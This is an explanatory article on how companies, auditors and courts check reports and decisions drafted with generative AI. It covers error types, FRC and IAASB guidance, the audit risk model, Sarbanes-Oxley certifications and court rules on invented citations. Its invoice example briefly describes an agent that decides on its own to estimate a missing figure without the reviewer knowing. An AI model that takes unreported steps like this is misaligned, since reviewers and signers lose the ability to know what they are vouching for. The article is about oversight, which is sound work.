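# Human assurance for reports and decisions produced with generative AI: sign-off, reliance and audit trails

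## How generative AI enters regulated reports and decisions, and how it errs

Generative AI systems, mostly built on large language models, produce text, figures or code in response to instructions. Companies use them to gather data for annual reports and to draft the text, and consultancies use them in studies for governments. In most of this work, a person still has to approve the result before it goes out. That person first needs assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence gathered for the purpose, that the information is free of errors large enough to matter. How much human checking this takes depends on where the AI is used in the work and what mistakes it makes there.

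The checking matters most for regulated disclosures, which are reports and statements that law or a regulator requires and whose accuracy has legal consequences. For example, US public companies file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors rely on these reports, and a false or misleading statement in them can bring civil and criminal liability. The organisation or person that produces a report is called its preparer, to distinguish them from an outside auditor or anyone else who checks it independently.

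### From invoice to published statement

A hypothetical manufacturer is legally required to publish a sustainability statement every year. An AI tool extracts 2,000 energy and emissions figures from the electricity, gas and fuel invoices for its sites, then drafts the text of the statement. After publication, the tool answers investors' questions about the statement.

The first step is extraction, in which the tool has to find the right number, its unit, the site and the period on each scanned invoice and put them in a table. Suppose one site's electricity bill for January shows 48,200 kilowatt-hours. The next step is calculation, which multiplies each quantity *q* by an emission factor *f*, the mass of carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, and adds up the results.

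total emissions = *q*₁*f*₁ + *q*₂*f*₂ + … 

With a factor of 0.2 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the January bill adds 9.64 tonnes. If the tool reads 482,000 kilowatt-hours, the bill adds 96.4 tonnes and the total is almost 87 tonnes too high, although every multiplication is correct. The tool then turns the totals, last year's statement and notes from site managers into paragraphs. A manager reviews the draft, a director signs it, and the company publishes it.

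Companies have handed parts of this route to AI. Mark Maurer of The Wall Street Journal reported on two of them in autumn 2025, and the story is available in the Controllers Council's *Meet the CFO's New Writing Partner*. ON Semiconductor, a US chip maker, has AI draft its financial reports, especially the sections with few numbers. Thad Trent, the chief financial officer (CFO), described moving from requests for single paragraphs to "Write the whole section for me". He was referring to the management discussion and analysis, where executives explain the results. The company's regulatory-reporting manager edits the draft and has less and less to change. AI also helps earlier by finding information for accruals, which record revenue and expenses before cash moves. The company's time from closing the books to reporting fell from ten days to about eight, and Trent planned to reach six.

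Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a Texas technology company, had not gone as far. It used a language model to predict analysts' questions on earnings day and to assess the tone of its executives' answers. Its CFO, Marie Myers, was preparing to have the model write a first draft of the financial statements, possibly for the quarter ending in January 2026. *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) described HPE as already doing this drafting, which went beyond Maurer's account. Later coverage concerns other work. *How HPE's CFO used AI to transform the 100-slide Monday meeting* (Estrada, 2026) described an internal weekly review, and CFO Dive repeated a claim that a tool HPE built with the consultancy Deloitte had shortened HPE's reporting cycle by about 40%.

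Such use was common in 2025 but far from universal. In an impromptu poll at a Financial Executives International event that April, 28% of attendees used generative AI to help prepare external reports, another 16% used it extensively, and 57% did not use it at all. Ash Mehta, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Maurer that companies sometimes ask AI to calculate an accounting entry but generally do not let it post one to the books. The SEC did not specifically require companies to disclose whether they had used AI to help compile a report, but according to KPMG (2026), some auditors now include the question in the statements they collect from companies each quarter. Many finance departments would struggle to answer it fully, because employees build their own automated workflows that nobody has catalogued.

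Some of these tools are agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and choose some of those steps themselves. If the manufacturer asks a model to read one invoice, a person has decided what happens next. An agent told to complete the energy table might search a mailbox for missing invoices, find none for one site and decide to estimate that site's figure. The person who later reviews the table did not make that decision and may not know about it.

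### Five kinds of error

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, sorts the faulty output of language models into five kinds. Its list, in the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), is for the technical teams of audit firms, but it fits a preparer's work just as well. In the manufacturer's case the five might look like this:

- Hallucination: the model makes information up. The March gas invoice for one site is missing, and the tool fills the gap with 31,400 kilowatt-hours, a number that appears on no invoice.
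- Omission: something that belongs in the output is absent. A site has two electricity meters, with the readings on separate pages of the invoice, and the tool takes only the first.
- Distortion: the output misrepresents what the source means or stresses. A site manager writes that new solar panels could meet a tenth of demand next year. In the draft they already do.
- Faulty reasoning: a conclusion does not follow or has no support. Gas use fell by 6%, and the draft credits new insulation, although the largest furnace stood idle for two months.
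- Inconsistency: the output contradicts itself, or departs from earlier output without justification. The fall in gas use is 6% in the summary and 9% in the table.

The FRC traces these faults to limits in the models. A language model reproduces statistical patterns in language, so its sentences can sound right but be wrong. It can learn only a finite amount from its training data, which may be out of date or biased. It can also consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so a tool given a very long batch of invoices may lose details from some of them.

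Some wrong figures come from outside the language model. The manufacturer's tool may use separate character-recognition software to turn scans into text, which can mistake a 3 for an 8. Small errors can also grow as one component passes its output to another. Users can also cause errors, for example by uploading last year's list of sites or asking for "a summary" without saying what matters. Even correct output can mislead an employee who reads a monthly figure as an annual one.

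### What shows on the page

A careful reader can catch the contradiction between 6% and 9% from the statement alone. Catching an unexplained change from last year also requires last year's statement. A reader can spot faulty reasoning when the flaw is in the argument itself, but would miss it in the furnace example. Insulation is a good reason for burning less gas, so only someone who knows about the furnace will object.

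The hallucinated 31,400 has the right unit and a believable size, so it looks like the figures around it. The reviewer learns that it is false only by asking for the invoice and finding that there is none. Distortion takes more effort to detect because the source does exist. Confirming that the site manager's note is on file would not reveal the error, so someone has to read the note and compare its meaning with the draft.

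Omissions are harder still to catch, because checking each figure against its invoice will not reveal them. The second meter has no figure in the table to check, so a reviewer could find all 2,000 figures correct and still publish a total that is too low. To find the omission, the reviewer has to start with a list of meters or of invoices received and look for each one in the table. Auditors call this check from document to record tracing, and the check from record back to document vouching.

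### Failures that became public

The public failures so far have mostly involved citations. Two in 2025 involved reports by Deloitte. In one, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the system that applies penalties to jobseekers, accepted the report and published it in July. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed its use of a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the firm agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review still stood.

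In Canada, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a health staffing plan, which it released in May 2025. That November, The Independent, a news outlet in the province, found at least four false citations in the plan. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, not to write the report, and it stood by its recommendations. In both countries, the client accepted and published the work before an outsider found the errors.

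Governments have had similar trouble with their own documents. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments, and South Africa's AI policy is among the known cases. A case from the United States is the best documented because it reached a court.

On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued two notices with new terms for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Every grantee would have to promote "body literacy", an understanding of how the body works in a state of health. Congress had reserved three quarters of the grant money for programmes that rigorous evaluation had already proved effective, so the studies behind the idea mattered legally. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the organisations that sued, looked up the seven articles that HHS cited and could not find five of them as cited.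 Two appeared to be entirely made up, and the other three resembled articles in different journals. A checker who searched for the titles and accepted a near match would have let those three through. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports from Talmor's sworn declaration that one of the real articles dealt with sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, while HHS had cited it on adolescents' decisions.

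In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that HHS had used AI. His *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred the department from implementing the policy while the case continues, but the court did not restore the grants that HHS had already cancelled. The phantom studies were one of several weaknesses, although press accounts such as HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) put them at the centre of the ruling. The judge also thought the new terms were likely too vague, at odds with the evidence and missing any account of how far they departed from earlier policy. The docket kept by Georgetown Law shows that the parties were still filing arguments in mid-September over whether to hold the grant money.

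These documents have very different legal standing. US law requires an agency to give reasons for its actions, so a court could test the HHS notices against their evidence. Deloitte's reports were advice under contract, and in Australia the remedy was a partial refund. The KPMG and PwC publications found in 2026 to contain invented citations are closer to marketing. Firms issue such papers to display their expertise, no regulator requires them, and an error mainly harms the firm's reputation.

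None of these was a company's regulated disclosure, which is only weak evidence that company filings contain fewer such errors. Anyone can check a citation in a library catalogue, but the invoices behind a sustainability statement are in the manufacturer's own files, so an outsider cannot discover that the March gas figure is made up. False citations may be prominent only because they are easy to expose.

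### Surveys of errors that reached outsiders

Evidence of errors in figures therefore has to come from people inside organisations, and most of it comes through surveys by companies with something to sell. Workiva, which makes reporting software, polled 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them C-level executives. In its *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. That is about 220 people if the percentage refers to the 847 C-level executives.

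The 26% includes both errors in board papers, which the company can still correct, and false statements to the market, so it is not the share of companies that have published an AI error. It does not show how many errors there were or how serious they were. It also leaves out errors that internal audit missed, so it may understate the share of companies affected.

Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reported that 45% of the same executives were very confident, and 39% somewhat confident, in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report without human review. Workiva also polled 367 institutional investors, who were warier. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reported that 89% of them worried about the accuracy of AI-generated information in disclosures and 47% actively looked for errors in it.

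Macabacus, which sells software for making and checking financial models and presentations, found a higher figure. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents to the company's survey believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The headline overstates this finding, because the respondents were individuals rather than firms, they were stating a belief, and the error may have reached only an internal decision-maker. Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached* (2026) mentions a survey of the company's 75,000 users but doesn't give the number who answered.

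Many of the 62% only suspected an error. Randall reports that 46% of them chose "probably, but no one noticed". That is about 29% of all respondents, which leaves about 33% with some firmer ground for reporting an error. If the 46% refers to all respondents instead, only 16% had firmer ground.

A December 2025 survey by Parseur, a company that sells data-extraction tools, comes closest to the manufacturer's situation. Accounting Today reported that 88% of the US business leaders surveyed were at least somewhat confident in the data feeding their analytics and AI systems, while 69% found errors in data taken from documents at least sometimes. This result doesn't give an error rate, so the manufacturer could not use it to estimate how many of its 2,000 figures are likely to be wrong.

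## What a level of assurance means

The manufacturer can hire an outside accountant to examine its sustainability statement and publish a conclusion for investors. Investors' confidence in that conclusion should depend on how much work the accountant did, and the international standards set two levels of assurance.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes these standards, which many countries use. ISA 200 sets out the aims of an audit of financial statements. ISAE 3000 covers assurance on other kinds of information, and ISSA 5000 covers sustainability statements for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner gathers evidence about information that someone else is responsible for, then gives a conclusion designed to increase users' confidence in that information. Here the accountant is the practitioner, the manufacturer is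 responsible for the information, and the investors are the users.

The practitioner looks for material errors, meaning errors whose size or kind could change a user's decision. The misread January electricity bill added almost 87 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the company emits 50,000 tonnes a year, the error is less than 0.2% of the total and few investors would care. If it emits 500 tonnes, the error is about 17%. Small errors can also be material when added together.

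### Reasonable and limited assurance

Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute confidence. Under ISA 200, the auditor must gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong opinion acceptably low. Some risk always remains, because auditors usually test samples, many figures rest on managers' estimates, and people can forge documents. Software can process far more data than a person can, so the IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2025) lists these inherent limitations among the issues that technology raises for its standards.

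For reasonable assurance, a practitioner gives a positive conclusion that, in their opinion, the statement complies with the reporting rules in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. They give a negative conclusion that nothing has come to their attention that causes them to believe the statement is materially wrong. The assurance this provides depends on how thorough the work was, so the report has to summarise that work.

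For limited assurance on the energy figures, the accountant might interview the energy manager, compare each site's consumption with last year's and ask about unusual changes. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would also test the company's controls, compare many more figures with their invoices and check that meters on an independent list appear in the table. ISSA 5000 sets a different depth of risk assessment for each level. For limited assurance, the practitioner considers which disclosures could contain material errors. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner also considers separate claims within each disclosure, such as whether the energy total is complete and accurate.

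The lighter work could easily miss the invented March gas figure because it is close to what the site normally uses. It might reveal the missing second meter, but only if last year's figure included that meter and consumption now appears to have dropped.

Limited assurance also covers a wide range. ISAE 3000 requires a meaningful level, one likely to raise users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount, and anything from there to just below reasonable assurance qualifies. Two companies can therefore publish the same negatively worded conclusion after very different amounts of assurance work.

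### Other kinds of checking

The manufacturer's own checks may be more thorough than an outsider's. A manager could compare all 2,000 figures with the invoices, but investors would have to trust the company's account of that check. Independent assurance comes from someone who did not prepare the figures and has no stake in them. AI tools can complicate that independence. In November 2026 the FRC published guidance on the subject for audit firms (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

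Tool certification is an organisation's testing and approval of an AI tool for a stated use. It gives confidence in the tool but does not confirm any particular statement. If the extraction tool read 99.5% of figures correctly in tests, the manufacturer should expect about ten errors in 2,000 figures, without knowing from the certificate which figures are wrong. An unfamiliar invoice layout from a new electricity supplier could cause more errors.

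A regulator's acceptance of a document is different again. US prospectuses must carry a notice that the SEC has not passed judgement on their accuracy. Audit regulators inspect some audits, usually after the auditor has signed, and an inspection does not replace the auditor's opinion.

### The audit risk model

Auditors often plan their work with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

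Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on figures that contain a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise if there were no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it.

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The auditor assumes that a material error will arise, so inherent risk is 1, and judges that the company's controls would stop half of such errors, so control risk is 0.5. Then:

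0.05 = 1 × 0.5 × detection risk

detection risk = 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10

The auditor therefore needs procedures with a 90% chance of finding a material error that the company's controls missed. Without any reliance on the controls, control risk would be 1 and the auditor could accept a detection risk of only 5%. For limited assurance, the practitioner might accept an overall risk of 20%, which would allow a detection risk of 40% with the original control risk. These percentages are illustrations. The standards do not fix an acceptable risk, and ISA 200 lets auditors rate the risks in words such as "high" and "low".

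The formula looks more precise than it is, because its inputs are judgements. Detection risk must also refer to the errors that the controls have already missed, which may be unusually hard to find. If the manager overlooked the invented gas figure because it looked normal, the auditor may well overlook it for the same reason.

### Where AI changes the risk

Inherent risk changes when AI prepares the figures. An auditor who already assumes a value of 1 cannot raise it, but still has to expect different errors. A clerk may type 84,200 instead of 48,200 but is unlikely to invent an invoice, which generative AI may do. Control risk may change too. A manager's review that was good at catching a clerk's typing errors may be bad at catching plausible inventions, so the auditor cannot carry over last year's 0.5 without reassessing it.

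Control risk changes when the manufacturer uses AI to check its own figures, and detection risk changes when the auditor uses AI to check them. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, similarly divided its October 2026 practice aid between companies' use of AI in financial reporting and auditors' use of it. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the institute advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through departments outside accounting.

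An AI check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the tool it checks. Suppose the manufacturer has a model read every invoice a second time, and the auditor lowers its estimate of control risk from 0.5 to 0.2. The permitted detection risk rises to 25%, and the auditor does less work. But if both readings come from the same model, it may misread a blurred 3 as an 8 both times. If the second reading misses 80% of material errors, the actual audit risk is 1 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, which is four times the target. The FRC recommends using different models because they may have different abilities and biases. It also sees some value in asking the same model to review its work under new instructions.

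An auditor's AI tool could examine all 2,000 invoices, which would remove the risk that a sample misses the errors. The tool could still misread an invoice, so some detection risk would remain.

### The FRC's framework

The FRC's March 2026 guidance covers how to judge such tools and sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories. The FRC describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator.

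The risk of deficient output is that the tool produces something wrong or incomplete. This risk includes the five kinds of error, as well as faults in other software, poor instructions and unreliable information sources. Agents add further causes, because the model that plans an agent's work may leave out part of the goal, choose unsuitable steps or attribute a conclusion to a component that never reached it. It may also lose track of the goal as it shortens its instructions to save space. Some agents stop at defined control points, where a person has to review or authorise the next step, but that person can also decide badly.

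The risk of misuse is that the auditor uses a correct output wrongly. In the FRC's example, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of everything in the contracts and does not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

When a methodology is non-compliant, the tool works and staff follow the firm's instructions, but the audit still fails to meet the standards because the instructions themselves are at fault. For instance, a tool that scans every contract may give weaker evidence about each one than an auditor's detailed test of a few. The firm can still use the tool if it does not overstate the evidence and the audit as a whole meets the standards.

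For deficient output, the FRC describes four sources of confidence:

- System design: developers can divide a long task into steps, leave arithmetic to ordinary code, reject implausible values and make the model cite a source for each statement.
- Tool certification: the firm tests the tool for a stated use on typical, unusual and deliberately difficult cases. It usually cannot examine the model's training data, so these tests may matter more than they would for other software. An updated model or a new use may require another round.
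- Staff education and governance: staff learn when the tool is suitable, how to instruct it and where it failed in tests. The firm may also limit them to instructions written by specialists.
- Human review and oversight: someone with the right knowledge examines the output or supervises the agent at its control points. A reviewer may need to form an independent view first and then compare it with the output.

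Firms can also try a tool with a few teams before they fully certify it, and these teams often perform all the usual procedures as well. KPMG did something similar with its first AI-driven audit of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized UK-listed companies. The firm ran it alongside a conventional audit, as Umesh (2026) reported in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*.

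More confidence from one source can reduce what a firm needs from another. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If staff write their own instructions, the central tests predict the tool's behaviour less well, and the review may need to be more thorough. One source can only partly replace another, because some work of each kind may be appropriate for every tool. The FRC does not specify how much testing offsets a given amount of review.

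The FRC also allows a firm to tolerate more errors from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes safer. Using a tool that overlooks some suspicious contracts may still be better than having an auditor pick a small sample by hand.

### Board minutes and contracts

One of the FRC's two hypothetical tools summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings for an auditor looking for risks. It divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the whole period and combines the results, citing passages throughout. The firm tests it on minutes from companies of different sizes and industries. Even so, the auditor must read the minutes to confirm that the summary is accurate and complete. The tool helps by directing the auditor's attention, and may bring out something the auditor would have missed.

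The other tool helps an auditor check revenue by searching contracts for signs that the company may have recorded it wrongly, such as refund terms or payments that depend on later events. It then gives each contract a risk score, and the auditor tests those above a threshold. The auditor considers whether the selection fits what is already known about the company, but does not have to review how the tool classified each contract.

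The main difference is how the auditor uses the output. The auditor's understanding of the company comes partly from the summary, so if it leaves out a lawsuit, later steps may not uncover it. The contract tool only selects which contracts to test, and the evidence about revenue comes from the auditor's own tests of them.

However, those tests cannot correct every mistake. Suppose a company has 400 contracts, of which 40 are high-risk, and the tool selects 60 contracts that include 34 of the 40. The auditor wastes some time on the 26 false alarms, but never tests the six high-risk contracts the tool missed. For these six, the firm depends on its certification tests, on other audit procedures that cover revenue, and on auditors who notice signs of a wider problem. The firm can also lower the threshold so that the tool selects more contracts and misses fewer high-risk ones. The FRC sees the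 main danger to the methodology here as overestimating the tool's effectiveness.

Testing for a refund clause, which a contract either contains or does not, is also easier than testing whether a summary includes everything important. The contract tool makes harder judgements too, and it refers doubtful cases to a person. The hypothetical firm also considered a more elaborate summariser that might have made reading the minutes unnecessary, but it doubted that current models would be consistent enough and judged reading to be a more efficient way to gain confidence.

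Both tools search business documents, but the manufacturer's extraction tool does not fit the contract example because its figures go straight into the published total without a later test of each one. The manufacturer would be closer to the contract example if it used AI to rank the invoices by likelihood of error and had employees check the highest-ranked ones.

### Can anyone inspect these judgements?

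The FRC leaves nearly every decision about how much to check to professional judgement. One objection is that a firm could then defend almost any amount of checking, and an inspector could not test the decision or compare it with another firm's.

The FRC reasons that the right amount of assurance depends on the tool and its use, and that it may be impossible to compare the strength of AI-produced evidence with that of traditional tests in numbers. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) adds that firms and the individuals responsible for audits remain accountable for their quality, and that the FRC was codifying good practice, not responding to failures it had found. That makes flexibility easier to defend, but it leaves no record of failures to show which combinations of checks are too weak.

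Auditors' published reactions mostly concerned gaps in the guidance. In *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, Daniel Clark regretted how little space the guidance gave to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, counted a single paragraph, though the FRC mentions the bias in several places. It hardly explains how to counter it. Clark also wanted advice on what to ask vendors, since most AI in audits comes as a feature of existing products. Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics and technology, pointed out that small firms lack the specialist teams that the FRC assumes.

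Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who was in the working group that contributed to the guidance, said no firm could guarantee the right output every time. This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but a firm can still set a maximum error rate for a stated use.

Inspectors already examine audit judgements. In the 2025 survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), inspectors made at least one finding in 35% of the audits they inspected (Ho, *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*). The figure does not show whether two inspectors would agree about the same audit. Some firms want more of this scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) quotes RSM US, which asked the US regulator to examine whether auditors "exercised sound judgment in critical areas"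 and to worry less about minor paperwork faults.

An inspector can therefore ask why a firm chose a certain amount of review and whether its test results support the choice. Comparing firms is harder, because two firms may both certify a tool for "contract review" but define that use differently, test it on different contracts and tolerate different numbers of errors. The objection is correct about comparisons between firms, at least until they report their results in a common form.

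### What the international bodies and the US regulator say

The IAASB heard similar concerns at eight roundtables in the second half of 2025. According to *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (IAASB, 2026), the 243 participants considered the existing standards sound but wanted help applying them to AI. Firms' practices varied widely, and participants wanted regulators to interpret the standards more consistently. The board chose non-binding guidance because it can publish and update guidance faster than standards.

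The first of four guides in the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* appeared on 11 November 2026. It explains what an AI tool is, who is responsible for its quality and how firms can assess the risks. The other three are scheduled for 2027 and cover checks before deployment (early in the year), use and oversight (spring) and monitoring after deployment (summer). None of the guides adds requirements. The binding rules may change separately, because the IAASB has also proposed revisions to its standards on audit evidence, analytical procedures and auditors' responses to risk. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* presents these revisions as an update for audits that use automated tools.

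The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), which has members from 56 jurisdictions, published a report on technology in April 2026. According to the South African Accounting Academy's summary, *IFIAR* (2026), the report supports using AI in audits that people lead, warns that auditors may rely on AI output without challenging it enough, and encourages firms to manage the risks through formal governance. *IFIAR* (2026) cautions that the report draws on information shared with the forum and is not a full assessment of how well the tools work.

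In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of public companies. Existing standards still govern most AI use in audits there (CalCPA, *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*). Firms have asked the board for AI guidance and consistent inspections, and in June 2026 it set up a process for firms to consult it (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*). Its chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but believes it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

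The manufacturer's invoices closely fit an existing US rule on electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor. The PCAOB requires the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and then to test either the information or the controls over it. If an AI tool converts suppliers' invoices before the auditor sees them, the auditor must also understand that conversion. The rule applies to financial audits, so for a US-listed manufacturer it would cover the energy costs in the accounts but not the emissions in the sustainability statement. Like the FRC, the PCAOB does not prescribe how much testing to do.

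## What a signature attests

A director signs the manufacturer's sustainability statement before the company publishes it. The signature might mean that the director has read the statement, has approved its publication or vouches for all 2,000 figures in it. Companies call all three sign-off, a named person's formal acceptance of responsibility for a document or decision. The signer's responsibility depends on which of these they did and on the words above the signature.

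### Five acts called sign-off

- Authorship is deciding what the document states. The AI tool drafts the paragraph on gas use, and the sustainability manager who instructs it and rewrites the result is the author for most purposes.
- Review is a person's examination of AI output before or after it is used. An analyst might compare every figure with its invoice or just read the draft for sense, and the company could call either a review. For decisions about individuals, the law has its own tests of whether such a review was real.
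- Approval is the decision that a document may go out. The board authorises publication, perhaps knowing that some figures are estimates.
- Certification of content is a statement that the information is correct. The director declares that the emissions total contains no material error.
- Certification of process is a statement about how people produced and checked the information. The director declares that the company tested the tool on last year's invoices and that staff looked for every meter in the table.

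If the invented March gas figure is large enough to matter and nobody notices it, the director's certification of content is false. The certification of process could still be true, because staff may have done everything it describes. The board's approval can't be false because it was a decision, though it may have been unwise.

Since August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI generated a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The article sets no standard for how thorough the review must be and requires no certification of content or process. If the manufacturer's statement counts as text on a matter of public interest, the manager's review and the company's editorial responsibility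 would probably exempt it. Investors would then not learn that AI drafted the text or how anyone checked it.

### What US chief executives and finance chiefs certify

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires much more explicit signatures. Under section 302, the chief executive and the CFO each certify every annual and quarterly report that their company files with the SEC. According to the text in the U.S. Code (2010), they certify that:

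- they have reviewed the report
- based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading
- based on their knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, have evaluated them within the 90 days before the report and have presented their conclusions in it
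- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by others with a significant role in the controls
- they have indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

In Section 302, the words "based on" the officer's knowledge apply only to the two statements about content. A CFO who does not know that an AI tool invented an expense can therefore sign those two statements truthfully. The statements about reading the report and evaluating the controls have no such qualifier. Section 302 thus combines a review, a qualified certification of content and a certification of process.

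The officers certify "the financial and other information" in the report, according to the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, the 2002 release that put Section 302 into effect. That includes a management discussion that AI drafted, as at ON Semiconductor. An officer can't add an exception for the parts that AI wrote, because the certifications must follow a set form, which the company files as an exhibit under the rule in the eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*. Section 302 does not apply to a sustainability statement published outside these SEC reports. It would apply to the manufacturer's emissions figures only if the manufacturer were listed in the US and put them in its annual report.

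Section 906 of the same act requires a second, shorter certification for reports that contain financial statements. The chief executive and CFO certify that the report fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects. The certification is not limited to what the officers know, but a false one is a crime only if the officer knows that the report does not meet the requirements. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets the penalty at a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. For a wilful false certification, the maximums are $5 million and 20 years. An officer who honestly missed an AI error has not committed this crime, although US courts can treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it.

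Officers can owe money under Section 304 even without that knowledge. If misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay bonuses and profits from selling company shares from the 12 months after the faulty report. The text does not require the misconduct to be their own. However, an honest mistake with an AI tool may not count as misconduct.

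It is less clear what an officer's knowledge should rest on. In *When AI Writes the Number, Who Has a Reasonable Basis to Certify* (2026), Shreyas Sampath, who manages finance projects at a large consulting firm, argues that it used to rest on a chain of people who could each explain their judgement, and that the chain has a gap when a model produces the number. Sampath believes an officer needs a "reasonable basis" for signing, but those words do not appear in section 302. The courts have also allowed officers some latitude. BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* describes the *New England Carpenters* case, in which a court treated officers' certifications about controls as statements of opinion. The investors who sued had not adequately alleged that the officers disbelieved what they certified or had failed to make a meaningful inquiry.

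### What a lawyer's signature certifies

A lawyer's signature on a US court paper carries a stricter duty to investigate. The law review article *Reasonable Inquiry* (1985) says the idea that the signature vouches for substance as well as form goes back at least to the nineteenth-century judge Joseph Story. Under Federal Rule 11, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, anyone who signs, files or later argues from a paper in a federal civil case certifies that it has no improper purpose, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims and denials have a proper basis. They certify this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

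Those last words make the standard objective, so honest ignorance is no defence if a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the problem. In *Business Guides* (1991), Justice O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court that the standard applies to clients who sign court papers. The company, a publisher of trade directories, had planted false entries in a directory and accused a competitor of copying them. A judge's clerk spent an hour phoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten supposedly false entries were correct. The company had believed its accusation but had not checked it, and the Court upheld the sanction against it.

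Rule 11 does not expressly require that cited cases exist. In *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21* (2026), Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, proposed adding a requirement that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". The addition would cover a lawyer who makes a sound legal argument but supports it with an invented case.

English lawyers owe the court a similar duty to check, as part of their professional obligations. In *Ayinde*, the High Court decided two cases together in June 2025. In one, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a claim against the London borough of Haringey, and the claimant's solicitors played the errors down when the council queried them. In the other, a solicitor relied on his own client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found the barrister's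 conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them. It also told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps against such errors, and warned that future inquiries would examine whether they had.

### Court rules on AI in late 2026

US courts have added their own requirements, which differ in what the signer must do. In November 2026 the federal appeals court in Denver adopted a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived, deciding or dismissing the appeal, or imposing costs (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The September proposal had also covered the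 legal analysis, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), which cites Reuters. The federal appeals court in New Orleans dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

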